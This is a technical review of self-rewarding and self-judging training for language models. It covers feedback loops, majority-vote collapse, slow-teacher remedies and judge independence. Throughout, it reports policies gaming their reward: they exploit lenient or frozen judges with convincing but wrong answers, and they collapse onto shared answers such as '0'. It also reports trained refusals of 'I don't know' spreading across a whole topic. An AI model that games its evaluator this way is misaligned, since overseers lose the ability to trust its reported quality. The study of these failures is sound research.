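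Take one pair, and let m be the policy's implicit reward for the correct answer minus its implicit reward for the wrong one. The policy ranks the pair correctly when m is above zero. Differentiating the loss gives the push that each label exerts on m, up to the learning rate:

trusted label: σ(−m)

self-made label: sign(m)·σ(−|m|)

Training on a trusted label always increases m, and the effect is strongest when the policy is most wrong. A self-made label makes m more positive if it is already positive and more negative if it is already negative, and this effect weakens as the policy becomes more confident.

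Let g be the share of labels that are trusted. If the policy ranks the pair wrongly, m is negative and the average push is:

g·σ(|m|) − (1 − g)·σ(−|m|) = g − σ(−|m|)

For a slight error, σ(−|m|) is close to one half. If fewer than half the labels are trusted, the average push is then negative and the error grows. It stops growing when σ(−|m|) equals g, which happens at:

|m| = ln((1 − g)/g)

Three of D2PO's synthetic tasks used one trusted label for every 16 silver ones. A self-judging policy with that mix has g = 1/17, so its error settles at ln 16, or about 2.8. It settles there because each trusted label then has 16 times the effect of a self-made one but is a sixteenth as common.

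| Self-made labels per trusted label | Size of the error when it settles | Probability the policy gives to the wrong answer being better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 80% |
| 16 | 2.8 | 94% |
| 32 | 3.5 | 97% |
| No trusted labels | No limit | Approaches 100% |

Random labelling errors lead to nearly the same algebra but the opposite result. Suppose a careful label would always favour the correct answer in a pair, but a fraction ε of the labels is flipped at random. The average push on the margin m is then σ(−m) − ε. The margin settles at +ln((1 − ε)/ε), which is +1.4 when 20% of labels are flipped, so the policy ends up fairly confident in the correct answer.

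Training a discriminator only on trusted labels pushes it towards the correct ranking with strength σ(−m), which is positive wherever it starts. In D2PO, a wrong discriminator can mislead the policy for a while, but once its ranking is corrected, its new silver labels push the policy back. Separate weights alone would not have this effect, because a separate reward model that trains on labels from its own scores follows the same equation as the self-judging policy.

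The derivation also implies that when the policy ranks a pair correctly, both kinds of label push m upwards. If fewer than half the labels are trusted, every pair therefore keeps its initial ranking. The loop makes wrong rankings harder to correct but creates no new ones, so it cannot explain a fall in a judge's accuracy.

### What the single pair leaves out

The derivation's main omission is generalisation between pairs. A DPO step on the renewal question changes weights that the policy also uses for reserved DVDs, so a wrong label can spoil rankings that were right, and a trusted label can repair rankings that the librarian never saw. The repairs may sometimes outweigh the damage. For example, D2PO's self-judging policy did best on Contrastive Distillation, the task with the smallest share of trusted labels, although the derivation predicts the most deeply entrenched errors there.

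The derivation also replaces separate training steps with a smooth average. In practice, if the policy only slightly prefers the wrong answer, one trusted label can flip its ranking, and self-made labels then reinforce the correct one. Training also doesn't return to the same pair indefinitely, because the policy keeps generating new answers. And if the policy is prompted to judge answers, as in Yuan and colleagues' method, its judgment can disagree with its implicit reward, which breaks the loop on that pair.

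With β = 0.1, an error of 2.8 means the policy must have multiplied the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by about a trillion, compared with the reference model. Such a large change is more plausible for long answers, because spread over 200 tokens it is about 15% per token.

Trusted labels may also work more slowly than the formula suggests. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports that DPO on human preference data seldom reversed a wrong ranking before the model began to overfit. Training mostly widened the gap on pairs the model already ranked correctly. The paper ranked answers by their plain probabilities, which is a harder test than ranking them by implicit reward.

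### Majority votes as a substitute for a judge

Testing what the derivation omits requires long training runs and a reliable measure of truth. Preference experiments rarely have both, but experiments on mathematical reasoning do. In these experiments, the label is a majority vote over the answers of the model being trained, and every answer that matches the label earns a reward. Training uses no trusted labels, but researchers can measure the model's true accuracy at any time with an answer key that it never sees.

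A vote only partly replaces a preference judge. It compares final answers, so it always selects the answer the model produces most often, whereas a judge that reads full responses can prefer a rare answer.

Wrong labels also do less harm in training with majority voting than in preference training. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were. When the most common answer is wrong, most of the other attempts are usually wrong in different ways, so they don't match the label and correctly get no reward. A wrong label on a preference pair always trains the model to favor the worse answer.

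### Early gains and later collapse

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most systematic of these experiments. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards that can be checked, for example against an answer key. The unsupervised version replaces the key with a signal from the model. The study does not cover general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues'.

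The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on true answers, and sometimes better. Later, the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more often, while its accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell. The researchers tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts for five self-generated rewards, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Combining the most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

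Training failed in different ways depending on the reward. With majority voting, performance declined gradually. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to endless repetition, because a model assigns very high probability to a phrase it has just repeated many times.

The starting model also mattered. The share of correct rewards collapsed within 40 steps for a Llama base model with 8 billion parameters, but stayed above 80% throughout for a small Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. He et al. attribute such differences to how often a model's confident answers are right before training begins.

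Results on individual problems mostly matched the single-pair derivation. The researchers trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, this time with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model became more confident in its starting answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

With 600 training steps in every case, training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems, but sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Across three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. He et al. suggest that a small set teaches the model isolated facts without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32, though that seems a small difference for such different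 outcomes.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained with self-generated rewards could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems they had been able to solve and gained only 0.7%, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### When wrong votes helped

Training on wrong labels does not always make a policy worse. He et al. selected 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its attempts. After 100 training steps, none of the most common answers matched the true answer, but the model had still improved on two competition benchmarks. In a related test, training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards led the model to solve two unrelated problems it had previously got wrong.

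They suggest that the model learns to commit to the answer it already favours, and that it does the same on other problems, where that answer may be right. Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish in the required format, which a wrong label can teach as well as a right one. Neither effect corrects the wrong labels, and the model remained wrong on the 32 training problems.

In a smaller experiment that more closely resembles preference judging, a model was prompted to grade its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Grading accuracy dipped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the grades, then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The damage faded, probably because checking a sum is much easier than finding one. Judgments of tact are rarely as easy to check, and the 1.7-billion-parameter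 base model succeeded with only one of two grading prompts.

### A parameter that all problems share

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes the loss of correct answers during training to parameters that many problems share. If training only sharpened the model's starting answer to each problem separately, correct answers should survive, however many problems there are.

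The theory starts with one problem that has two possible answers, "yes" and "no". The policy says "yes" with probability p, answers three times and takes the majority. A sampled "yes" earns a reward if at least one of the other two answers agrees, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². For a sampled "no" the probability is 1 − p². The difference between the two is 2p − 1, and the average push on the log-odds of "yes" is:

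F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor directs the push towards the option the policy currently favours, and the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the push as the policy becomes certain. At p = 0.5 the average push is zero because the vote is equally likely to go either way. F reaches its maximum of 0.096 at p = 0.79.

Ding then connects N problems through one shared parameter. The log-odds for problem i are:

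z_i = u_i + λ·v

Here u_i belongs to that problem alone, v affects every problem, and λ sets how strongly. In a language model, v could stand for anything that moves all answers the same way, such as a liking for short answers or for a particular number. With learning rate η, training changes the log-odds at this average rate:

dz_i/dt = (η/N)·F(z_i) + η·λ²·⟨F⟩

⟨F⟩ is the average of F over all problems. Training on a problem changes that problem's own parameter and also v, which all problems share. As N grows, each problem gets a smaller share of the training, so its parameter takes longer to settle, while v changes as fast as before.

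If half the problems lean towards "yes" and half towards "no", their pushes on v cancel. This balance is unstable while p lies between 0.21 and 0.79. If chance sampling tilts v slightly towards "yes", the problems that lean towards "yes" become a little more certain, and those that lean towards "no" become a little less so. Within that range, a more certain problem pushes harder, so the "yes" side tilts v further. Outside it, a more certain problem pushes less, and the tilt shrinks.

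The outcome depends on whether the problems settle before the tilt becomes large enough to overturn them. The tilt wins when the number of problems exceeds roughly:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / ( λ²·ln[ F* / F(a) ] )

δ is the size of the initial tilt, a is the problems' starting confidence in log-odds, and F* is the maximum of 0.096. Less certain models have a smaller F(a), so they collapse with fewer problems, which fits He and colleagues' finding that less certain base models fared worse than their fine-tuned versions.

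In a simulation with λ = 0.1 and starting preferences of about 62% to 38%, the critical number was 536. Above it, the votes became unanimous while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Doubling λ would cut the critical number to just over a fifth of its value. The critical number is close to the threshold in the language-model experiments only by coincidence, because it depends on the chosen λ and nobody has measured this coupling in a language model.

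Sharing parameters can also protect a model. If learning one problem makes the policy more certain of the answers it already favours on other problems, it settles on answers to all of them sooner. When this effect was strong enough in the simulation, adding problems no longer caused collapse.

### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the idea on small Transformers that decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The networks learned the task from some correct labels, then continued training on majority votes alone. For one ordinary network, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

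A second design ran the network on the digits, ran it again with the two halves exchanged, and subtracted the second output from the first. This made a common drift impossible, because any change that raises both outputs equally cancels. None of the 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared parameter back.

The second figure is more convincing. Collapse here means giving most problems the same answer. Swapping the halves of the input always reverses the second design's answer, so it must answer "yes" to exactly half of all possible inputs, which rules out this kind of collapse almost by construction. A better test would be whether those balanced answers were still correct. The runs with the added parameter, however, show that voting finds and amplifies a shared direction when one exists.

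Balanced answers can still be wrong. In another experiment, Ding rewarded an ordinary network for keeping the overall numbers of "yes" and "no" even. With a strong enough bonus, none of 24 runs ended with one answer for everything, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The networks had learned an arbitrary rule that split the inputs evenly. The theory predicts this, because a network has many shared directions, and blocking the strongest lets the next one grow.

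The theory is less successful at forecasting collapse. Measurements taken before training ranked the networks fairly well by risk, but the average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, while 71% of runs collapsed. One network had almost no predicted risk and still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The study did not test a pretrained language model.

At least one failure in a language model looks like a shared direction. In *Co-rewarding*, a study of ways to stabilise voting, a model trained on majority votes worked through a fraction problem correctly and reached the right sum of 142, but gave 0 as its final answer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a policy can win every vote by answering "0" to every problem, which is the kind of common answer that v represents.

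In preference training, a preference for long answers could play the same role, because it shifts the scores of many pairs at once. Answers grew longer in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which fits the theory, but ordinary length bias in the judge would also explain it. Most published runs use thousands of prompts, so they would exceed a threshold of a few hundred if one applied to preference training.

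### Labels that follow the policy more slowly

Two remedies leave the labels self-made but loosen their connection to the current policy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried this in two ways. In version I, an outside model rewords each problem, and the policy's majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. Version II takes the votes from a teacher, a second copy of the policy that changes slowly. After each step, the teacher's weights become:

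new teacher = α·old teacher + (1 − α)·current policy

α starts near 0.99 and rises towards 1, so the teacher hardly moves by the end. A third version combines the teacher with the reworded problems. The table gives accuracy for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on about 14,000 problems from the English version of the set that He and colleagues used. GSM8K consists of fairly easy word problems, and the other two tests are harder.

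| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 21.1% |
| Vote by the current policy | 64.1% | 73.4% | 40.8% |
| Vote on a reworded problem (I) | 75.9% | 73.8% | 43.8% |
| Vote by a slow teacher (II) | 91.9% | 77.8% | 48.5% |
| Slow teacher and reworded problems | 90.5% | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Answer key | 85.1% | 83.6% | 52.9% |

Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding collapse. When the same model trained on a different set of 7,500 problems, ordinary voting reached 90.1% on GSM8K and the slow teacher reached 88.9%. Rewording was less reliable than the teacher. Version I stayed stable on the smaller set but collapsed on the larger one, perhaps because the current policy votes on both wordings and can give the same wrong answer to each.

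Bai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *M-GRPO*, took three quarters of the votes from the current policy and one quarter from a slowly updated copy. With ordinary voting, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 61.5% to a peak of 79.2% on MATH500 and then fell to 47.5% by the end of training. With the slow copy, it finished at 79.7%, close to the peak under ordinary voting.

Taking more votes from the current policy postponed the collapse but did not prevent it, even when Bai and colleagues used up to 128 attempts per problem. Similarly, in Ding's simulations, going from 3 to 16 attempts raised the critical number of problems from 548 to 1,557 but did not remove the threshold.

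### What the remedies say about the cause

The slow teacher starts with the same weights as the policy and has no more access to the true labels, so its first labels are just as likely to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that label accuracy rose steadily with the slow teacher, while under ordinary voting it rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. The collapse therefore depends on how quickly the labels follow the policy, not only on the initial error rate.

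A teacher that never changes also avoids the feedback loop, but it cannot improve, an objection Yuan and colleagues also raised to frozen reward models. Its label accuracy stayed nearly flat in the same comparison. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on GSM8K was 88.4% with the frozen teacher and 94.0% with the slowly updated one. This result suggests that a judge can benefit from the policy's progress without copying the policy at every step.

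The success of M-GRPO suggests that the slow copy helps before the current policy has settled. The slow copy casts a quarter of the votes, so it can change the result only when the current policy's own votes are close. This fits Ding's simulations, in which the outcome was decided while many problems were still uncertain.

It is still unclear whether a slow teacher prevents collapse or only postpones it. The teacher eventually absorbs whatever the policy learns, including its mistakes. The training curves in *Co-rewarding* cover about 38,000 visits to a problem (roughly 300 steps of 128 problems), while the most stable run by He and colleagues collapsed after about 68,000 (four passes through 17,000 problems). Gupta and Joshi conclude that stabilisers that use no outside signal only delay collapse and cannot correct a shared belief that is wrong from the start. Running the slow teacher several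 times longer would test whether it only delays collapse. Masking only the wrong labels in an ordinary voting run would show more directly how much of the damage they cause.

The remedy may also transfer poorly to preference judges. A voting teacher solves the problem itself and never reads the policy's answers, so the policy cannot influence it with persuasive wording. A preference judge has to read the answers, so the policy can exploit it, and its scores can also inflate under self-play. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which the reward was a model's confidence in the policy's text. The policy learned to exploit a frozen scorer within about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted 150, so separating the judge from the policy made training fail sooner in that case.

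## Do separate weights make a judge independent of the policy?

Because a preference judge has to read the policy's answers, separate weights may not be enough to protect it. A judge can be independent of the policy in three ways:

- Its weights are separate, so training the policy does not change the judge.
- Its labels are separate, so the judge does not learn from labels that it or the policy made.
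- Its verdict is independent, so the judge works out what the right answer is without leaning on the answer it is grading.

Suppose the library keeps its judge on another machine and trains it only on the librarian's labels. The policy outputs, "Renewals are free for all members, so you can renew the reserved book today." The judge accepts the answer because it is fluent and includes a reason. Its verdict therefore depends on the policy's wording, even though its weights and labels are separate from the policy's.

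| Arrangement | Separate weights | Learns only from outside labels | Verdict formed without the policy's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that judges itself (Yuan and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| Reward model updated on its own labels (SAVE) | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen reward model, or D2PO's discriminator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slow voting teacher (*Co-rewarding*) | Yes, but they follow the policy's | No | Yes |

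### A policy trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou had a policy judge its own answers, so the judge was not independent in any of these ways. The policy was the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, trained on GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, without an answer key. Answers that scored at least 0.5 were accepted, and DPO then trained the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Zhou ran two rounds with each of three random seeds and checked the results on 1,319 test questions, using an answer key that was not used in training.

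| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Answers that were correct | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 0.651 | 0.906 |

To see where the inflation came from, let FPR, the false-positive rate, be the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Let FNR, the false-negative rate, be the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between acceptance and accuracy is then:

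gap = (1 − accuracy)·FPR − accuracy·FNR

The judge rejected about 3.6% of correct answers before training and 3.5% afterwards, which gives:

before: 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

after: 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716

Nearly all the growth comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts. The measured gap after training was slightly larger, at 0.735, because it averages three seeds, while the 0.906 comes only from the seed that Zhou calls the most conservative.

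A control experiment kept the same data and algorithm but chose the preferred answers by exact match with the answer key. The gap changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy, because a judge cannot accept more than all of the answers. This limit follows from the definitions, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable bound. It is still a useful guide to risk, because the maximum gap is 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time but only 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time.

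Zhou deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy by turning off the model's thinking mode and making it reply in a fixed format with only a final answer and a trace of its working. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap was only 0.086 to 0.125. The judge was still lenient in one of these runs, accepting 54% of wrong answers after training, but the policy gave few wrong answers. The large gap is therefore evidence about tasks that a policy usually gets wrong.

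The inflation also varies with the random seed. When Gemma-3-12B served as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

### Frozen judges accepted the new errors too

In the main experiment, training changed the judge along with the policy, so contamination could have caused the inflation. Zhou tested this by giving the policy's wrong answers to a frozen copy of the original model. The copy accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written afterwards. In the same test, the acceptance rate rose from 44% to 93% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 89% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

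The frozen copy's weights were the same in both measurements, so the policy's answers must have changed. The wrong answers the judge accepted became shorter on average, with a clean layout and faulty arithmetic. The test does not rule out some contamination of the live judge, but exploitation alone is enough to explain the inflation.

A frozen judge works no better when it supplies the reward from the start. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* describes reinforcement learning with two small Qwen policies and eight frozen judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in twelve pairings. The policies wrote out full solutions to GSM8K problems, so this test did not depend on suppressing their reasoning. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 0.04 in any pairing. Under the weakest OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while the judge came to accept nearly everything.

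Replacing the judge's reward with a reward for correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 0.054, so the judge had limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy made no clear gain under either reward, perhaps because training was short.

Judge quality made a large difference. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers before training also held up better during it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the twelve pairings. But size did not guarantee that a judge would hold up, as three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, lost between 37% and 85% of their initial ability to reject wrong answers.

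These errors can be ordinary. In one solution that the strongest judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

These experiments did not compare each frozen judge with a live version of itself under the same training. In experiments with another method, RLME, live and frozen judges led to similar accuracy.

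### How much a judge favours its own answers

Shared weights could also do harm if a model prefers its own answers. Several studies have reported this self-preference, usually by counting how often a judge picks its own answer over a better one. But a model that got a question wrong may also be poor at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) separated these explanations by repeating the experiments of four earlier studies with an extra comparison. Wherever a judge had written the worse answer, they replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer by another model and asked the judge to choose again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

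For example, Qwen2.5-72B got 50 questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When it compared its own wrong answers with correct ones, it gave its own an average 62% probability of being better. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. Self-preference therefore accounts for about 19 points of the 62, and the rest reflects poor judgment of those questions.

Across 16 models and nine datasets, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance. The rest of the self-preference varied. On MMLU, it grew from 3 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 19 points for the 72-billion-parameter one. Asking judges to reason step by step before choosing reduced the effect in some cases and increased it in others.

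The reanalysis changes the explanation for the bias more than it changes the risk to a policy that trains on its own verdicts, because a wrong label does the same damage whether the judge favoured its own style or did not know the answer. The result also gives a rough idea of how much separate weights alone could help. A separate judge always grades another model's answers, and in these experiments that removed only about a tenth of the measured bias.

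In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a different test and found that more capable models often showed as much self-preference as weaker ones, or more. They had two models score answers by 20 other language models to 100 questions, and treated scores within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale as equal. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer from an equal pair, and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include its answers. Having judges compare answers on several separate qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

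The main uncertainty is whether the pairs were equal in quality. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66, so some of the apparent bias could reflect quality differences that the models missed. Neither study trained a policy on the biased verdicts, so they don't show whether the remaining self-preference grows over repeated rounds.

### An argument for sharing weights

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that shared weights can make reward hacking harder. If the policy and the judge share most of their weights, a change that helps the policy hack the reward will usually disturb the judge too, and the judge's training will counteract the change. If their weights are separate, the policy can change without affecting the judge.

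One system translates planning tasks from ordinary language into a formal description, which a program called a solver then tries to solve. The policy can cheat by writing an easier problem than the one it was given. A single Qwen model with 7 billion parameters has three roles: an actor that writes the description, a judge that predicts whether the solver will succeed, and an editor that repairs failures. The roles share about 95% of the weights, and each has roughly 1.67% to itself.

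The theorem considers one small training step. Let J be the actor's reward and C its true correctness. The direction that raises reward without a matching gain in correctness is:

g = ∇J − a·∇C, with a > 0

A step Δθ of length one yields a hacking gain of g·Δθ. The best step for the cheating policy points along g, as far as the architecture allows, and its gain equals the length of the part of g that lies in the allowed directions. If g is random and equally spread in all directions, with standard deviation σ, that length is about σ√d for d allowed directions. This gives:

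separate models: gain ≈ σ√P, where P is the number of weights in the actor

shared model: gain ≤ about σ√h, where h is the number of weights used only by the actor

With the figures above, P is about 60 times h, so sharing would reduce the largest gain by a factor of √60, or nearly eight.

The result depends heavily on which steps the theorem allows. For the shared model, the theorem counts only steps that don't affect the judge or the editor. But a policy that judges itself can also gain from a step that makes the judge score more generously. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the solver's results would correct this, because they supply the judge's training labels. A judge trained on self-generated labels has no such correction, which is why rewards in *RecurSE* became inflated.

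The theorem also assumes that training the judge and the editor constrains every direction in the shared weights. If k directions remain unconstrained, the limit rises to σ√(h + k). The main training run used about 12,000 solver interactions, which can supply gradients in at most tens of thousands of directions out of more than six billion. A finite run does not disprove the assumption, which concerns all possible tasks, but the protection during that run could have been much weaker than the formula implies. Real gradients are also far from equally spread, and a policy takes many steps rather than one.

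The experiment does not settle the matter. On one set of planning problems, the shared model succeeded 71% of the time, while three separate 7-billion-parameter models never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues describe this result as consistent with the theorem. But a policy that had learned to cheat would pass the solver's check with unfaithful descriptions, and the separate models never passed it. An actor trained alone also scored zero, so the separate models probably just failed to learn the task.

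There is better evidence that a judge trained on outside results helps. Without a judge, 33.3% of the descriptions that the solver accepted misrepresented the original task, compared with 6.4% in the full system. This supports using separate labels, but it doesn't show whether a separate judge with the same labels would have done as well.

### Other model families and panels of judges

Judges from different developers have different weights and were trained on different data, so they might make different mistakes. Zhou tested this by giving the trained Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers to other judges. The panel in the last row accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it.

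| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The policy had trained only on its own verdicts, yet judges from other model families also accepted its new errors. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, but its acceptance rate for correct answers fell from 75% to 65%, so it became much worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

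If the three panel members made mistakes independently, the panel's error rate would be the product of their individual rates, which is 24% before training and 47% afterwards. Both are well below the rates in the table. After training, the panel did hardly better than Llama alone. These figures come from one seed. Across all three seeds, the panel's average error rate rose to 65%.

Using the panel as the reward did not help. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the reward, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Training against Llama alone left a gap of 0.40 between acceptance and accuracy, compared with 0.61 on the same 128 test questions when the policy judged itself. A judge from another model family can therefore limit the inflation but does not prevent it.

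Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel provides. The nine judges came from seven families and included models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

The nine judges decided how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their average error correlation was 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual abilities would have reached about 94%. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never provide the equivalent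 of more than 2.6 independent votes.

Some of the shared errors may arise because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 independent votes on a preference test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure of 3.5 for ten open-weight judges, and finds that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed does not eliminate shared errors.

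Neither test involved a policy trained to get the panel's approval. Zhou's results suggest that such training makes the problem worse, because the policy moves towards answers that all the judges accept.

### Which of a judge's errors the policy inherits

A judge's mistake does limited harm if the policy repeats it only on the question where it occurred. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 reinforcement-learning runs to study what carries over to new questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run trained on 750 questions and was tested on about 750 others.

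A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers more often than other judges did, but mostly on training questions. The difference was 34 percentage points on those questions and 3 points on new ones, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

Wrong rejections had a very different effect when they shared a theme. With its usual threshold, a Qwen judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies never learned to say "I don't know", so Yue and Vance made it stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. Llama had correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire, but the strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on questions outside the training set. It said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but still named the capitals of present-day states.

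When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 94% of the capitals it had not been naming, so the knowledge was still in the model.

Yue and Vance showed that the twelve verdicts were the cause by copying a more lenient judge's decisions and changing only those twelve by hand. Llama withheld 5% of the former-state capitals in the test when all twelve were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. At the strict setting, it even withheld most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

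An isolated wrong label has little effect on other questions, but a few wrong labels can change a policy's behaviour on a whole kind of question if the policy can recognise that kind. If the library's judge rejected a handful of correct answers about reserved DVDs, the assistant might stop answering questions about DVDs altogether.

Zhou's results seem to conflict with this, because that policy's wrong answers fooled the judge on new questions too. The results may differ because a policy can reuse a convincing way of setting out a calculation on other questions, whereas a wrong capital fits only one. Yue and Vance found that an answer's form does carry over. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

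Yue and Vance combined five judges by majority vote, but this jury did not remove the blind spot. They set it to accept 35% of answers, the same share as the strict single judge. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers about capitals of former states, and the trained policies withheld 85% of those capitals for Qwen and 95% for Llama. The judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three in the comparison also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

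Strictness explains part of this result. If a share ρ of the answers is correct and a judge accepts only a share A of all answers, it must reject at least this share of the correct ones:

1 − A/ρ

About 83% of Llama's answers were correct, so any judge that accepts 35% of them must reject at least 58% of the correct answers. Llama still lost half of its former-state capitals under a control that rejected correct answers at random and led to about as many "I don't know" replies. The jury was also better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones overall. At a looser setting, it would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but the researchers did not train a policy with that setting.

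### Answering before judging

The most effective change in these experiments was to make the judge reach its own answer. Zhou first told the Qwen3-4B judge to solve each problem itself and to reject the policy's answer when unsure. It still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The test used only 128 questions, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one wrong answer.

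The likely explanation is that the judge leans on whatever answer it sees. A simple bound makes this testable. If a judge forms its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so:

FPR ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems alone, so as a judge it would accept at most 7% of wrong answers if it solved each problem independently. A judge that accepts 71.9% cannot be doing so, regardless of its instructions.

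Completely hiding the policy's answer worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after the policy's training. The effect was not specific to Qwen, since a Llama judge that first committed to an answer accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

The order of the steps may not be the only cause. The ordinary prompt had the judge give its score before its explanation, so it had little chance to work through the problem first. The new procedure also replaced the judge's overall impression with a check for whether two answers matched exactly.

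The same method prevented inflation when it supplied the reward. In three new training runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This reward kept the policy from exploiting the judge, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

Yue and Vance obtained a similar result without a separate judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 matched, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, the resulting policies scored within 0.2 points (on a 100-point scale) of policies trained with the real answer key. They withheld only 9% to 11% of the former-state capitals they had known.

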